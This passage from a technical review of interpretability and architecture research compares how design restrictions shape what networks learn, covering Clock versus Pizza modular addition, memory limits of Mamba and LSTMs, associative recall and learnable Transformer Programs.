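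Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, make a stronger claim. They argue that networks with fixed and learned attention also share the same geometry in their first layer after attention, where the Clock and the Pizza should differ most. Their argument starts from what they call a simple neuron, a unit whose value before the ReLU is

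cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where φ and ψ are its phases for the first and second input. If the two phases are equal, the expression becomes

2 cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)

This is the Pizza's average projected onto the direction φ. On the 12-hour dial, every unit with equal phases has a value of zero for both pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8). A unit with φ = 0° and ψ = 180° has a value of 1.73 for the first pair and 1 for the second, so its values distinguish the pairs.

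Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that the phases determine the shape that all units of one frequency form together. If each unit has the same phase for both inputs, the patterns of activity fill a disc, and two numbers describe the pattern for any pair of inputs: the sum of the cosines and the sum of the sines of the inputs' angles. Otherwise it takes four numbers, the cosine and sine of each angle separately, and the patterns lie on a torus, the surface of a ring. Simple neurons cannot form the Clock's circle, on which the position depends only on a + b.

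*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) uses gradient flow to explain how units come to have a single frequency and aligned phases, which may be why such units are common. The paper's theory covers a two-layer network with squared activations trained on every possible input pair, so it does not establish what learned attention does.

To see which shape real networks form, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues first examined a Pizza network and a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues published. They took one group of same-frequency units from each. In both groups, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variance, which indicates a disc. If Clock networks multiplied the inputs before this layer, as Zhong and colleagues' description requires, the patterns should have formed a circle.

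The researchers then trained 703 networks of each of four designs, all with a modulus of 59. Two designs were transformers, one with fixed attention and one with learned attention. The other two had only fully connected layers, which received either the sum of the two embeddings or the two embeddings concatenated. For each unit, the researchers recorded which pair of inputs produced the strongest response. After they adjusted for frequency, units with equal phases peaked where the two inputs were equal.

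To compare designs, they calculated the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two sets of points have the same distribution. The main figure in their paper gives a discrepancy of 0.0237 between fixed and learned attention when each unit is located by the peak of its responses. Locating units by the centre of their responses instead gave 0.0181. The paper's appendix gives 0.0338 and 0.0210 for the same comparisons. All four are small, although the appendix reports that the differences are too large to be due to chance. The table shows the appendix's values for the peaks and for Zhong and colleagues' two measures.

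| Designs compared | Peaks of the units | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed and learned attention | 0.034 | 0.775 | 0.208 |
| Added inputs and fixed attention | 0.097 | 1.273 | 0.753 |
| Added inputs and learned attention | 0.124 | 0.969 | 0.708 |
| Concatenated inputs and fixed attention | 0.199 | 1.350 | 1.226 |
| Concatenated inputs and learned attention | 0.172 | 1.236 | 1.099 |
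| Added and concatenated inputs | 0.289 | 1.347 | 1.249 |

Networks with concatenated inputs learned a torus. Their units had many combinations of phases, and the units' combined response was about equally strong for all pairs of inputs. Zhong and colleagues had also noticed that concatenating the inputs instead of adding them led to very different behaviour.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues confirmed the shapes by counting connected pieces, loops and enclosed hollows. Discs, circles and tori all have one piece, but a disc has no loops or hollows, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two loops and one hollow. They applied this method to 100 networks of each design at depths of one, two and three layers. The first layers of the two transformers and the adding network mostly formed discs, and those of the concatenating network formed tori. Later layers moved towards a circle in every design.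 The method sometimes misclassifies a circle with a small hole as a disc, which explains some of the discs in the final scores.

The torus result is clearer evidence for the design view than the original contrast between the Clock and the Pizza. A network that concatenates its inputs can give both the same incoming weights, and it then computes exactly what a network that adds them would. It could therefore have learned the disc, but training led it to a torus, much as training led linear networks of different designs to different classifiers.

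### What the reanalysis leaves open

The older measures do not fully support the claim that fixed and learned attention give the same result. The gap in distance irrelevance between networks with fixed and learned attention was about a sixth of the gap between networks with added and concatenated inputs. For gradient symmetricity, it was more than half. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the transformers are very close on all metrics.

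They argue that the gap arises because both measures mainly detect whether units have unequal phases. Networks with learned attention ranged widely between the two fully connected designs, and fixed attention made unequal phases harder to learn. Neither measure could distinguish some networks with learned attention from those with fixed attention. This overlap is evidence against two sharply separate types, but it is compatible with a difference in degree, where learned attention usually takes a network further from the pure Pizza.

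The reanalysis also draws inconsistent conclusions about the adding network, depending on which measure it uses. The main text describes the network as nearly the same as both transformers because all three form discs. The appendix concludes from the older measures that the transformers are far from plain vector addition.

Networks with similar first layers can still use different algorithms. The position of a point on a disc limits the information that the next step receives, but it does not determine what that step does. Starting from the same disc, one network could let its scores shrink near the centre, which would produce Pizza scores, while another could correct for the distance, which would produce something close to Clock scores. The second wave that Yip and colleagues found is a partial correction of this kind.

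The strength of the evidence from the discs also depends on where the Clock multiplies its inputs. Zhong and colleagues attribute the multiplication to attention, which comes before the fully connected layer, and the discs are good evidence against that account. Yip and colleagues place the multiplication in the fully connected layer itself, and a disc before the ReLU would not rule out every version of that account.

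The small part of the variance that lies outside the disc may also matter. If a unit's two phases differ by 11.5°, nearly two of the 59 steps around the circle, only 1% of its variance falls outside the disc. But the disc gives almost no information for nearly opposite inputs, so that 1% may help decide the answer. The theorem gives a disc only when the phases match perfectly, and in the transformers they did not.

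Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found one such difference. In networks with learned attention, a few first-layer units also responded directly to the sum a + b. They describe attention as a weak nonlinearity that cannot make all the units do this. An experimenter could test whether those few units matter by removing them. If the network then made more mistakes on nearly opposite inputs, learned attention would be adding a Clock-like step to a mostly Pizza-like network.

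The networks with learned attention also trained with three times the learning rate and 25 times the penalty on large weights, so it is hard to attribute the remaining differences between the two groups to design. The training settings are less likely to explain the similarity, since they would have to cancel out an effect of the design.

Neither group reproduced Zhong and colleagues' procedure. Zhong and colleagues trained their networks on all the training pairs at each step, using AdamW with strong weight decay, and their standard-width networks had 512 hidden units. The new networks were trained with Adam on batches of 59 pairs and had 1,024 hidden units. If Zhong and colleagues are right that larger fully connected layers favour the Pizza, the new networks with learned attention may have been more Pizza-like than the originals. But the disc in the published Clock network is evidence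 that this isn't the whole explanation, as is McCracken and colleagues' finding that simple neurons dominated the first layer across many learning rates and weight penalties.

It is less clear how far the reanalysis applies to the two-thirds of one-layer transformers in which Zhong and colleagues found no circular embeddings. Some of these may use ordinary circles that the test missed. The test requires each of the first four principal components to be almost a pure wave. But if two circles are equally large, a principal component can mix both, and an equal mixture of two frequencies scores 0.5 instead of the required 0.995, even if each unit has only one frequency.

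But the theorem applies only to simple neurons, and a unit's peak doesn't show whether it is simple, because every kind of unit has a peak. The fits to individual units are better evidence, and they were good in the first layer. To settle the question, researchers would need to run those fits on the networks that Zhong and colleagues filtered out, including those whose embeddings formed a line.

### Choosing the level at which to compare algorithms

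The two sides also define the Pizza differently. Zhong and colleagues define it by the scores' dependence on a − b, because real circuits are more complicated than their worked example. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues define it by the disc in the first layer. A network with a disc and scores that barely change with a − b is therefore closer to a Clock by the first definition but is a Pizza by the second.

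| What is compared | Fixed and learned attention | Added and concatenated inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Answers after successful training | The same | The same |
| Overall strategy (combining clues from several circles) | The same | The same |
| First-layer geometry | Nearly the same | Different |
| Sensitivity of the scores to each input | Different on average, with overlap | Very different |

A defender of the task view can cite the second row as evidence that modular addition leads every design to the same strategy. The third row supports the design view, but there the way the network combines its inputs matters most, and learned attention makes little difference. According to the fourth row, attention matters more. None of these conclusions contradicts the measurements behind the others.

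Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that all the designs approximate one map from a torus to a circle and differ only in the steps between. In their view, the disc is a flattened torus, so universality still holds. But flattening loses information. The pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) are separate points on the torus but the same point on the disc, so a network with a single disc cannot compute the map correctly for both. It needs further circles or corrections that a network with a torus does not need. Sharing an overall map is also not enough to make two algorithms the same, since insertion sort and merge sort turn the same input into the same output but are different algorithms.

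One way to choose between levels of description is to compare what they predict. The approximate Chinese Remainder account predicts how the number of frequencies grows with the modulus, without distinguishing Clock from Pizza. But an engineer who removes all but one circle needs that distinction to predict which sums will fail. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, the Pizza network lost all accuracy at certain distances between the inputs, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on distance.

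Researchers still use both levels of description. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of modular multiplication, describes the Clock and the Pizza as two algorithms for the same task, then cites the approximate Chinese Remainder account as unifying them.

Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, distinguish the algorithm from the circuit that carries it out. They trained fully connected networks with concatenated inputs and a modulus of 31, and varied the optimizer and how each unit receives its learning signal. Every training method that generalized produced the same wave-based computation, and their checks ruled out the Pizza algorithm. This fits the evidence that how a network combines its inputs has a large influence, and suggests that the optimizer has little influence on the algorithm in this network design.

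The training procedure did change how many units the network used. Standard training with Adam used the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 units in the first layer. When Sager and colleagues gave every unit a learning signal of the same size, the number rose to about 254, while accuracy on new pairs fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. The networks that used more units performed better when the researchers deleted units at random. The networks that used fewer learned modular subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using units that had been nearly unused before.

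## Which restrictions ordinary training can make up for

A transformer with fixed attention can still learn modular addition, because its other layers can compute the answer. Training can't make up for a restriction that leaves the network unable to represent any solution. If a solution remains but is harder to find, the network may need more examples or more steps, or may learn a different algorithm.

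When a network fails to learn a task, the failure alone doesn't show whether the design ruled out a solution or gradient descent missed one. A proof can sometimes settle the question, and some of the clearest proofs are about sequence models with a fixed-size memory.

### Copying with a fixed-size memory

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) studies the task of reading a string and then copying it. Its argument covers every recurrent model with a fixed-size memory, including LSTMs and Mamba. Once such a model has read the whole string, it can copy only from what its memory holds. If two different strings leave the memory in the same state, the model produces the same output for both, so it copies at least one of them wrongly.

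Suppose the memory holds 10 bits, which gives it 1,024 possible states. There are 17,576 strings of three letters, so the model can copy at most 1,024 of them, or 5.8%. With |S| states, D possible tokens and random strings of length L, the chance of an error is at least

1 − |S| / Dᴸ

Each extra letter multiplies the number of strings by 26, so the memory has to grow in proportion to the length of the string. This holds for any number of weights and any amount of computation per token, so a larger network with the same memory also fails, however it is trained.

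A transformer avoids this limit because it keeps activations for every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text. Jelassi and colleagues constructed a two-layer transformer that copies a string by finding the last n tokens it has written in the original and writing the token that comes next there. For example, if it has just written "ban" and the only "ban" in the original is followed by "d", it writes "d".

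The lookup can go wrong only if the same run of n tokens occurs twice. In a random string of 1,000 letters, the chance of a repeat is at most about 8% for runs of five letters and about 1 in 200,000 for runs of eight. Trained transformers seem to work similarly. When the researchers planted repeated runs in the strings, accuracy hardly changed for runs of up to four tokens but fell for runs of five or more.

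### Failures on strings that would fit

The counting argument applies only to strings that are too long for the memory. A memory of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each could hold about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. A string of 300 random letters would fit into 45 such numbers, yet the fixed-memory models had trouble with strings of this length.

Mamba, the best of the fixed-memory models, needed a hundred times as many examples as transformers with about 160 million weights to learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters. An LSTM with 40 million weights did not learn the task with the same amount of training. Fixed memory made the solution harder to find but did not rule it out, and more data made up for the restriction in Mamba's case.

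But the extra training gave the models equal scores on short strings without teaching them the same procedure. Jelassi and colleagues trained all the models on strings of up to 50 letters until they copied these perfectly, then tested them on longer ones. The accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM fell to zero almost immediately as the strings got longer, while a transformer that used the position encoding from the researchers' construction stayed nearly perfect up to 1,000 letters.

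Fixed-memory models do well when the task lets them discard most of the input. In another test, the models received a string and a short key, and had to output the tokens that followed the key in the string. Mamba and the LSTM did badly on strings longer than those in training when the key came after the string, but handled them perfectly when it came first, because they then only had to store the key until it appeared in the string.

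The same weakness appears in models trained on ordinary text. Jelassi and colleagues gave Pythia transformers and Mamba models a list of names and phone numbers, then asked for one person's number. With 70 or more entries, the smallest transformer (410 million weights) did better than the largest Mamba (2.8 billion), although Mamba models were generally slightly better at predicting text than transformers of the same size. The larger Mamba models had enough bits to store some of the texts they failed to copy. The counting argument can't explain those failures, so how the models learn to use their memory must also matter.

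### Tracking five objects

Following the order of five objects takes hardly any memory. There are 120 possible orders, so seven bits are enough. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, nevertheless showed that Mamba and an earlier state-space model, S4, cannot follow arbitrarily long series of rearrangements with a fixed number of layers. The obstacle is the way these models update their memory:

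hᵢ = Aᵢhᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢxᵢ

Here h is the memory, x is the input, and A and B are matrices. S4 uses the same A at every step. Mamba's A depends on the input but is diagonal, so it can only rescale each entry of the memory separately. The product of diagonal matrices doesn't depend on their order, but the result of a series of rearrangements can. With three objects, swapping the first two and then the last two gives a different result from making the same swaps in reverse order.

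Several layers together might still recover the order, so the proof needs a stronger argument. Merrill and colleagues show that circuits with a fixed number of layers of simple gates can compute everything these models compute, however long the input. Most researchers believe that such circuits cannot track five objects, but nobody has proved it. The limit on state tracking therefore depends on a conjecture (TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ in complexity theory), while the limit on copying can be proved by counting alone.

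Transformers have the same limit on state tracking. The transformers described earlier that followed 100 rearrangements are consistent with this limit, because their algorithms need more layers as the sequence grows.

Merrill and colleagues also trained models on three groups with 60 elements each and recorded how many layers they needed for more than 90% accuracy. A recurrent network with a nonlinear update needed one layer, whatever the sequence length. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers for longer sequences in the two groups where the order of multiplication matters.

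In one of these two groups, fixed-depth circuits can do the task, so the proof does not explain the failure. The models may be unable to express a solution for some other reason, or gradient descent may have trouble finding it. Merrill and colleagues leave both explanations open.

### Changing how the memory updates

Two changes remove the limit on state tracking without enlarging the memory. One is to pass the memory through a nonlinear function at every step. This turns the model into an ordinary recurrent network, which is hard to train quickly because each step needs the result of the one before. The other is to let each input determine the whole matrix A, including its off-diagonal entries. Merrill and colleagues built a model of this kind that learned to track the rearrangements with one layer.

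Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, found that an even smaller change helps. They began with parity, the task of saying whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. A memory of one number can do this if each 1 in the input multiplies that number by −1 and then adds 1, so that, starting from 0, it alternates between 0 and 1.

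Mamba's multipliers lie between 0 and 1. If the multiplier is 0.5, the memory goes 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and approaches 2. Once the differences are too small for the computer to store, odd and even counts have the same stored value. Grazzi and colleagues prove that no model of this type with a fixed number of layers can compute parity for sequences of every length if all the eigenvalues of its A matrices are zero or positive. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a direction that it does not turn.

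After training on sequences of up to 40 symbols, models with multipliers from 0 to 1 did no better than guessing on longer sequences. Models with multipliers from −1 to 1 were perfect up to 256 symbols and needed no extra training data.

The same change helps DeltaNet, a model whose matrix is A = I − βkkᵀ, where I leaves the memory unchanged, k is a direction of length 1, and β is between 0 and 1. Suppose the memory holds the numbers 3 and 7, and k is (1, −1)/√2. With β = 1, multiplying by A gives 5 and 5, so the memory no longer shows which number was where. Doubling β to 2 swaps the numbers, giving 7 and 3.

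One layer can then follow any series of two-object swaps. *DeltaProduct* (2025) describes a model that multiplies several such matrices at each step. Four swaps are enough to produce any rearrangement of five objects.

Removing one limit can leave others in place. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (2026) reviews a diagonal model in which one layer can track any group where order does not matter, but cannot simulate a flip-flop, which holds a value until an instruction replaces it. None of these changes helps with copying, because the number of memory states is still fixed.

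### Associative recall with and without attention

Models of different designs may do the same task in different ways. In associative recall, a model reads pairs such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1", then sees the key "C" again and has to answer with its value, "3". In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small models of seven designs on sequences of 32 such pairs.

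A two-layer model can solve this by induction, as the induction heads described earlier do. The first layer copies information about each key to the position of its value, so the position of "3" also records that it comes after "C". The second layer uses this link to copy the "3" when "C" appears again. Another method, direct retrieval, does both steps in one layer and puts the result at the final "C", called the query.

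To distinguish these methods, Arora and colleagues replaced the key with a wrong one, which made the models fail. They then restored the original activations at a single position between the two layers. If restoring them at the value's position recovers the right answer, the model had stored the link there. The table gives the average probability that the widest model of each design assigned to the right answer.

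| Design | Original input | Wrong key | Restored at the value | Restored at the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100% | 4.8% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 84.7% |
| Hyena | 29.9% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 29.9% |

Based, which combines a simplified form of attention with short convolutions, uses induction as the transformer does. Mamba and DeltaNet do nearly as well but retrieve the answer directly at the query, in one layer. Other researchers found that the features of Mamba and Pythia overlap broadly, but that overlap would not reveal this difference. The difference may matter for longer lists, because Arora and colleagues, citing Jelassi and colleagues, note that direct retrieval scales less well than induction.

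Mamba is usually described as a recurrent model, but it also depends on a short convolution. Before each recurrent step, the convolution blends each token with the three before it. Mamba failed to learn the task when Arora and colleagues removed the convolution or limited it to the current token, but succeeded when the convolution included just one earlier token.

The researchers then looked inside Mamba's layers and found that, in nine of the ten networks that had learned the task to some extent, the convolution moved information about a key to the position of the next key. In the example, the position of "F" then contains information about both "C" and "3", and the recurrent part stores the pair. Arora and colleagues conclude that Mamba does perform a kind of induction, because it first links the pair and later retrieves it. Whether this counts as the same algorithm depends on the level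 of description, as with the Clock and the Pizza.

In another task, a grammar determined which tokens belonged together, so a key could be several tokens away from its value. Mamba performed best. It learned the task even without its convolutions, reaching 93.4%, compared with 92.2% for Based with its convolutions. Restoring activations at the value now recovered the answer, so Mamba had learned the two-layer induction that transformers use.

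Mamba's recurrent layers can carry out the transformer's method, but gradient descent finds a convolution-based method first if one exists. The result does not extend to every recall task, since Mamba without convolutions failed on adjacent pairs. The networks were also small and trained on artificial data.

### Learning convolution and symmetry from data

For images, a fully connected network can express the restricted solution, as the earlier example of copied filters showed. But for a 32 × 32 image in a single colour, a 3 × 3 filter has nine weights, while a fully connected layer with an output of the same size as the image has about a million. To reach the restricted solution, training would have to bring almost all of these to zero and make the rest repeat the filter's nine values.

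Neyshabur (2020), in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, trained fully connected networks with a method that repeatedly sets small weights to zero. The networks kept mainly connections between nearby pixels, and their accuracy came much closer to that of convolutional networks. This shows that a different training procedure can replace much of the design restriction, but it doesn't show that ordinary gradient descent will do the same.

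Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-Driven Emergence of Convolutional Structure in Neural Networks*, trained small fully connected networks to distinguish two kinds of artificial image. The networks developed filters that each covered a small area and together covered the whole image, much like those of a convolutional network. This depended on features such as sharp edges, which correlations between pairs of pixels do not capture. The structure of the data thus replaced the restriction to local connections, although nothing forced the filters at different positions to be identical.

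Data can also matter more than design in determining which features a network uses. If a picture shows the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin, a network can classify it by shape, as a cat, or by texture, as an elephant. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that design had only a small effect on this preference, while data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images, had a much larger effect. Networks trained with blurred, noisy and recoloured copies, and with less severe cropping, classified most such pictures by shape.

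Symmetry in physics allows a more direct comparison between design and data. If we rotate a scene of colliding objects, their later movements rotate with it. An equivariant network has this rule built in, but an ordinary network has to learn it, for instance from randomly rotated copies of the training scenes. *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer et al., 2024) compared transformers of both kinds on collisions between rigid bodies.

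Brehmer and colleagues found that ordinary transformers caught up with equivariant ones trained on the same number of original scenes when they were also given rotated copies and enough passes through the data. But with equal computation, the equivariant transformers did better at every budget tested, so training on rotated copies can replace the built-in symmetry only by using more computation.

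### Restrictions that speed up modular addition

A restriction can also help by removing solutions that would delay the right one. Networks trained on modular addition often fit all their training sums long before they get new sums right, a delay called grokking. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (Yildirim, 2026) tested whether restricting one-layer transformers before training would shorten this delay. The task was addition modulo 113, and the networks trained on 30% of the possible pairs.

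Each part of a transformer reads from and adds to a shared vector. In one restriction, Yildirim rescaled this vector to length 1 after every addition, so that the network could not store information in its length. He also limited the scores for the possible answers to between −10 and 10. The other restriction was uniform attention, which gives the two numbers and the equals sign a weight of one third each.

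The table shows how many training steps networks with learned attention took to generalize, averaged over ten seeds. LayerNorm and RMSNorm are standard ways of rescaling activations that still let the network adjust the activations' size.

| Design | Learning rate 0.0001 | Learning rate 0.0006 |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | 54,160 | 7,800 |
| RMSNorm | 51,240 | 7,300 |
| Length 1, with weight decay | 2,400 | 1,560 |
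| Length 1, no weight decay | 2,480 | 820 |
| Length 1, no weight decay, circles in the starting weights | 2,100 | 711 |

Without weight decay, networks with the length restriction trained about 22 times as fast as those with LayerNorm at the lower learning rate and about 10 times as fast at the higher one. Raising the learning rate alone made the LayerNorm networks train seven times as fast. All the networks in the table eventually reached 100% accuracy on new sums, so longer training made up for the missing restriction.

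In Yildirim's controls, limiting the final layer alone did not remove the delay in LayerNorm networks, so the restriction on the internal vector mattered too. The restriction also helped with modular multiplication, where the average time to reach 95% accuracy fell from 28,220 steps to 2,200 without weight decay.

In the most informative control, networks had to combine two rearrangements of five objects. Eight of ten LayerNorm networks generalized within 100,000 steps, but none of the 20 networks with the length restriction did, although they fitted the training examples perfectly. If the restriction made optimization easier in general, it should have helped here too. Yildirim concludes that it helps only when it suits the structure of the task. He does not claim that the restricted networks cannot express a solution, and training might produce one with a different learning rate or more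 steps.

The evidence on uniform attention is weaker. With LayerNorm, all ten networks reached 100% accuracy on new sums within 20,000 steps. Yildirim reports that these networks skipped the usual delay, but he gives their best accuracy and an example training curve rather than an average number of steps. These runs also changed how quickly AdamW updates its estimate of the size of the gradients, so the comparison with learned attention does not isolate the effect of attention.

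Yildirim argues that uniform attention helps because it prevents the network from treating a + b and b + a differently, so the network can't memorize ordered pairs. But LayerNorm networks with uniform attention also reached about 99% accuracy on the rearrangements, where order matters. A network that ignored order would give the same answer for both orders, so it could be right on only about 53% of all pairs. The LayerNorm networks must have used some information about order, so uniform attention did not fully impose the symmetry that Yildirim uses to explain its benefit.

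To examine the final computation, Yildirim kept only the five strongest frequencies in the networks' scores, and accuracy stayed above 99% in the successful configurations. This is good evidence that the length restriction led to the same general solution with circles, only sooner. The hidden activations were less uniform. Waves in a + b explained at most about 54% of their variance in LayerNorm networks. In networks with the length restriction, they explained at most about 29% with weight decay and 63% without it.

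However, the frequency test doesn't distinguish the Clock from the Pizza, because both produce scores with the same frequencies. Yildirim suggests that the length restriction favours the Clock, but fixing the length of the whole vector still lets the lengths on separate circles vary relative to one another, as the Pizza requires. He also describes the Pizza as relying on memorization, but uniform attention led to the Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues studied, and those networks generalized. Yildirim did not test for either algorithm, and he does not report the circuits of the uniform-attention networks separately.

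A looser version of the length restriction may suit more varied data. Yildirim cites nGPT, a transformer design by Loshchilov and colleagues that also keeps its vectors at length 1 and reportedly trains 4 to 20 times as fast on language. nGPT adds learned scaling factors, which he thinks let the network work around the restriction where it does not fit.

### What more text can and cannot replace

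Language requires both exact recall and state tracking, so engineers increasingly build hybrids that combine attention layers with recurrent ones. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) describes a task that needs both abilities, in which the model has to follow a series of updates to a pointer and then retrieve the item the pointer ends on. Under standard assumptions, a hybrid can do this in general, while a model with only attention layers or only recurrent layers of the type in question cannot.

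*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a design also helps with ordinary language. The researchers replaced three out of every four attention layers in Olmo 3, a transformer of about 7 billion weights, with a version of DeltaNet that allows negative eigenvalues. They kept most other settings the same. The layers they removed could attend only to nearby text, so the original transformer was restricted too.

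The hybrid matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens, and reached the same loss on web text with 35% fewer. The transformer made up for its design by training on about twice as much text as the hybrid to match it on MMLU, and about one and a half times as much to match its loss on web text.

The gain on long texts is harder to attribute to the design. On a test with 64,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 85.0 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9, but the researchers had adapted the two models to long texts in different ways. When they used the same method for both, the hybrid scored 76.9. More than half of the 14-point gap therefore came from the difference in adaptation methods.

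It is also unclear why being able to solve pointer tasks should help with a knowledge test. Merrill and colleagues theorize that a more expressive design learns more efficiently even on unrelated tasks. The formal tasks in their proofs are closest to running computer code, yet the hybrid scored lower than Olmo 3 on code after the main stage of training (17.1 against 19.6). After a second stage, it scored slightly higher (32.9 against 32.1).

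How a network updates its memory can matter more than how much memory it has. *M²RNN* (2026) reports that hybrids with nonlinear recurrent layers predicted text better than similar hybrids with Gated DeltaNet layers, despite having a third as much recurrent memory. Replacing a single recurrent layer with a nonlinear one brought comparable gains in accuracy.

But a model can predict text well without learning to track a state. *Improved state mixing in higher-order and block diagonal linear recurrent networks* (2026) compares recurrent models with about 210 million weights. The two that predicted text best retrieved a fact planted in a long passage almost perfectly but detected anagrams no better than chance. The paper's explanation is that few tokens in the training text depend on tracking a state. Adding more DeltaProduct-style matrices likewise greatly improves state tracking but hardly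 changes how well a model predicts text.

More text of the same kind may do little to teach a model state tracking, even if its design allows it, because lacking the skill barely increases the training loss. Examples that require state tracking would increase the loss for a model without the skill, so gradient descent would push the model toward learning it. If the design cannot express the computation, these examples would only expose the failure.

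## Whether networks restricted to be readable learn the same computations as ordinary ones

Some designers restrict a network so that people can read how it works. If a readable network learned the same computation as an ordinary one trained on the same task, researchers could study the readable network instead of slowly reverse-engineering the ordinary one. Whether the two networks learn the same computation depends on how many solutions the restriction allows and whether it changes which solution training finds.

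### Transformers that convert into Python

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) trained transformers that a computer can translate exactly into Python code. Researchers could already turn handwritten RASP programs into network weights, but had no general way to turn trained weights into a program.

In an ordinary transformer, all the parts add their results to one shared vector at each position, where the results overlap. A Transformer Program gives each result its own slot. The vector starts with one slot for the token and one for its position, and every attention head adds another. A slot with ten possible values consists of ten numbers, one of them 1 and the rest 0, so its value is easy to read.

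An attention head in a Transformer Program usually copies information from one position, whereas ordinary attention blends information from many. The head's rule pairs each possible value of one slot with a single value of another. For example, if the rule pairs position 5 with position 4, position 5 copies whatever a chosen slot holds at position 4. If several positions match, the head uses the nearest, and if none match, it uses the start of the sequence. Some heads count the matches instead of copying. The fully connected layers become lookup tables with two inputs, which have 64 rows if each input can take eight values. The network then adds up learned scores for each possible answer and outputs the answer with the highest total.

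Gradient descent can't make these choices directly, because no small step leads from one slot to another. During training, each choice is therefore a mixture of all the options, in which option i has the share

exp((φᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((φⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

Training adjusts the numbers φ, while g is random noise and τ is a setting called the temperature. If φ + g is 0.5 higher for one of two options, that option's share is 54% at a temperature of 3 and almost 100% at 0.01. Friedman and colleagues lower the temperature from 3 to 0.01 during training, then keep only the most likely option for each choice. A fixed procedure then converts the network into Python.

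On short inputs, the best programs got more than 99% of the output tokens right on five of seven algorithmic tasks, including sorting a list and reversing a string. On longer inputs with larger vocabularies, their accuracy fell much more sharply than that of ordinary transformers, and the gap was over 50 percentage points in the hardest case.

### Reading a learned program

One of these programs is small enough to follow completely. The input alternates letters and numbers and ends with a letter, as in "a1b2b2a". The network has two layers with one attention head each, and it has to output the number that followed that last letter earlier in the input, which is 1 here. Friedman and colleagues trained five networks from different random weights and kept the best, which got every test sequence right.

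The first-layer head copies the previous token into a slot at each position, so the slot at the "1" contains "a". The second-layer head attends to a position whose slot contains the current letter and copies the token at that position. For the final "a", that token is the "1". Ordinary transformers use this same induction method for recall, so the readable design led to a familiar algorithm on this task.

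The Python code also pairs position 9 with position 0 instead of position 8 in the first head's rule, which nobody would do on purpose. This is harmless because every sequence ends with a letter at position 9, and the second head only needs to know which letter comes before each number. Any other entry for position 9 would work as well, so the data doesn't determine which entry is learned.

The restrictions also leave about 2 × 10²² possible programs, so the design alone doesn't force training towards a single one. The first head can assign its two available slots to three roles in 8 ways, and its rule can map each of ten values to any of ten values, which gives 10¹⁰ possible rules. The second head has three slots to choose from, which gives 27 assignments and another 10¹⁰ rules. Many of these programs compute the same function, but the total doesn't include the different scores that training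 could set for the answers.

### Learned and handwritten ways to sort

To sort a list of digits, a person writing in RASP might count how many of the digits are smaller than each one. In the list 3, 1, 4, one digit is smaller than 3, so 3 goes in second place. Friedman and colleagues examined a learned sorting program with over 99% accuracy and found a collection of rules of thumb instead. One attention head in its first layer searches for a different digit depending on the place in the output:

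| Position in the output | Digit the head searches for |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 3 to 6 | 4 |

If the head finds the digit, it raises that digit's score at that position. For the input 3, 1, 4, 1, it correctly raises the score of 1 in the first two positions and of 4 in the last. It also raises the score of 4 in the third position, where the right answer is 3, so other parts of the program have to outweigh it. The program has about 300 lines of Python, not counting the table of scores.

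The design partly causes this difference. Counting smaller digits requires a "less than" rule, in which 3 matches 0, 1 and 2, but a Transformer Program's rules pair each value with only one other. When Friedman and colleagues allowed several matches in early experiments, the programs performed similarly but were harder to understand.

The design does allow a systematic method. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) showed this in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs* by hand-writing a three-layer program that sorts by counting how often each digit occurs. The learned program therefore depends on training as well as on the design.

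The string-reversal task is a more direct example of this. A handwritten solution needs only two layers with one head each. The first head finds the position of the marker that ends the string, a lookup table subtracts the current position from it, and the second head copies the token from the resulting position. If the marker is at position 4, position 1 copies from position 3.

Friedman and colleagues initialized a network of this size with parts of the solution, then trained it on strings of up to 16 tokens drawn from vocabularies of up to 16 tokens. The table shows the accuracy of three runs for each setup.

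| Parts that started from random values | Accuracy of the three runs |
|---|---|
| Everything | 23.2%, 23.6%, 24.1% |
| Only the contents of the lookup table and the final scores | 99.9%, 99.9%, 80.8% |
| Those, plus the slots that the lookup table reads | 95.1%, 94.1%, 95.3% |
| Those, plus the first head's rule | 99.1%, 83.9%, 78.2% |
| Those, plus the slots that the first head reads | 35.5%, 44.1%, 41.8% |
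| Those, plus the second head's rule | 37.9%, 40.3%, 18.5% |
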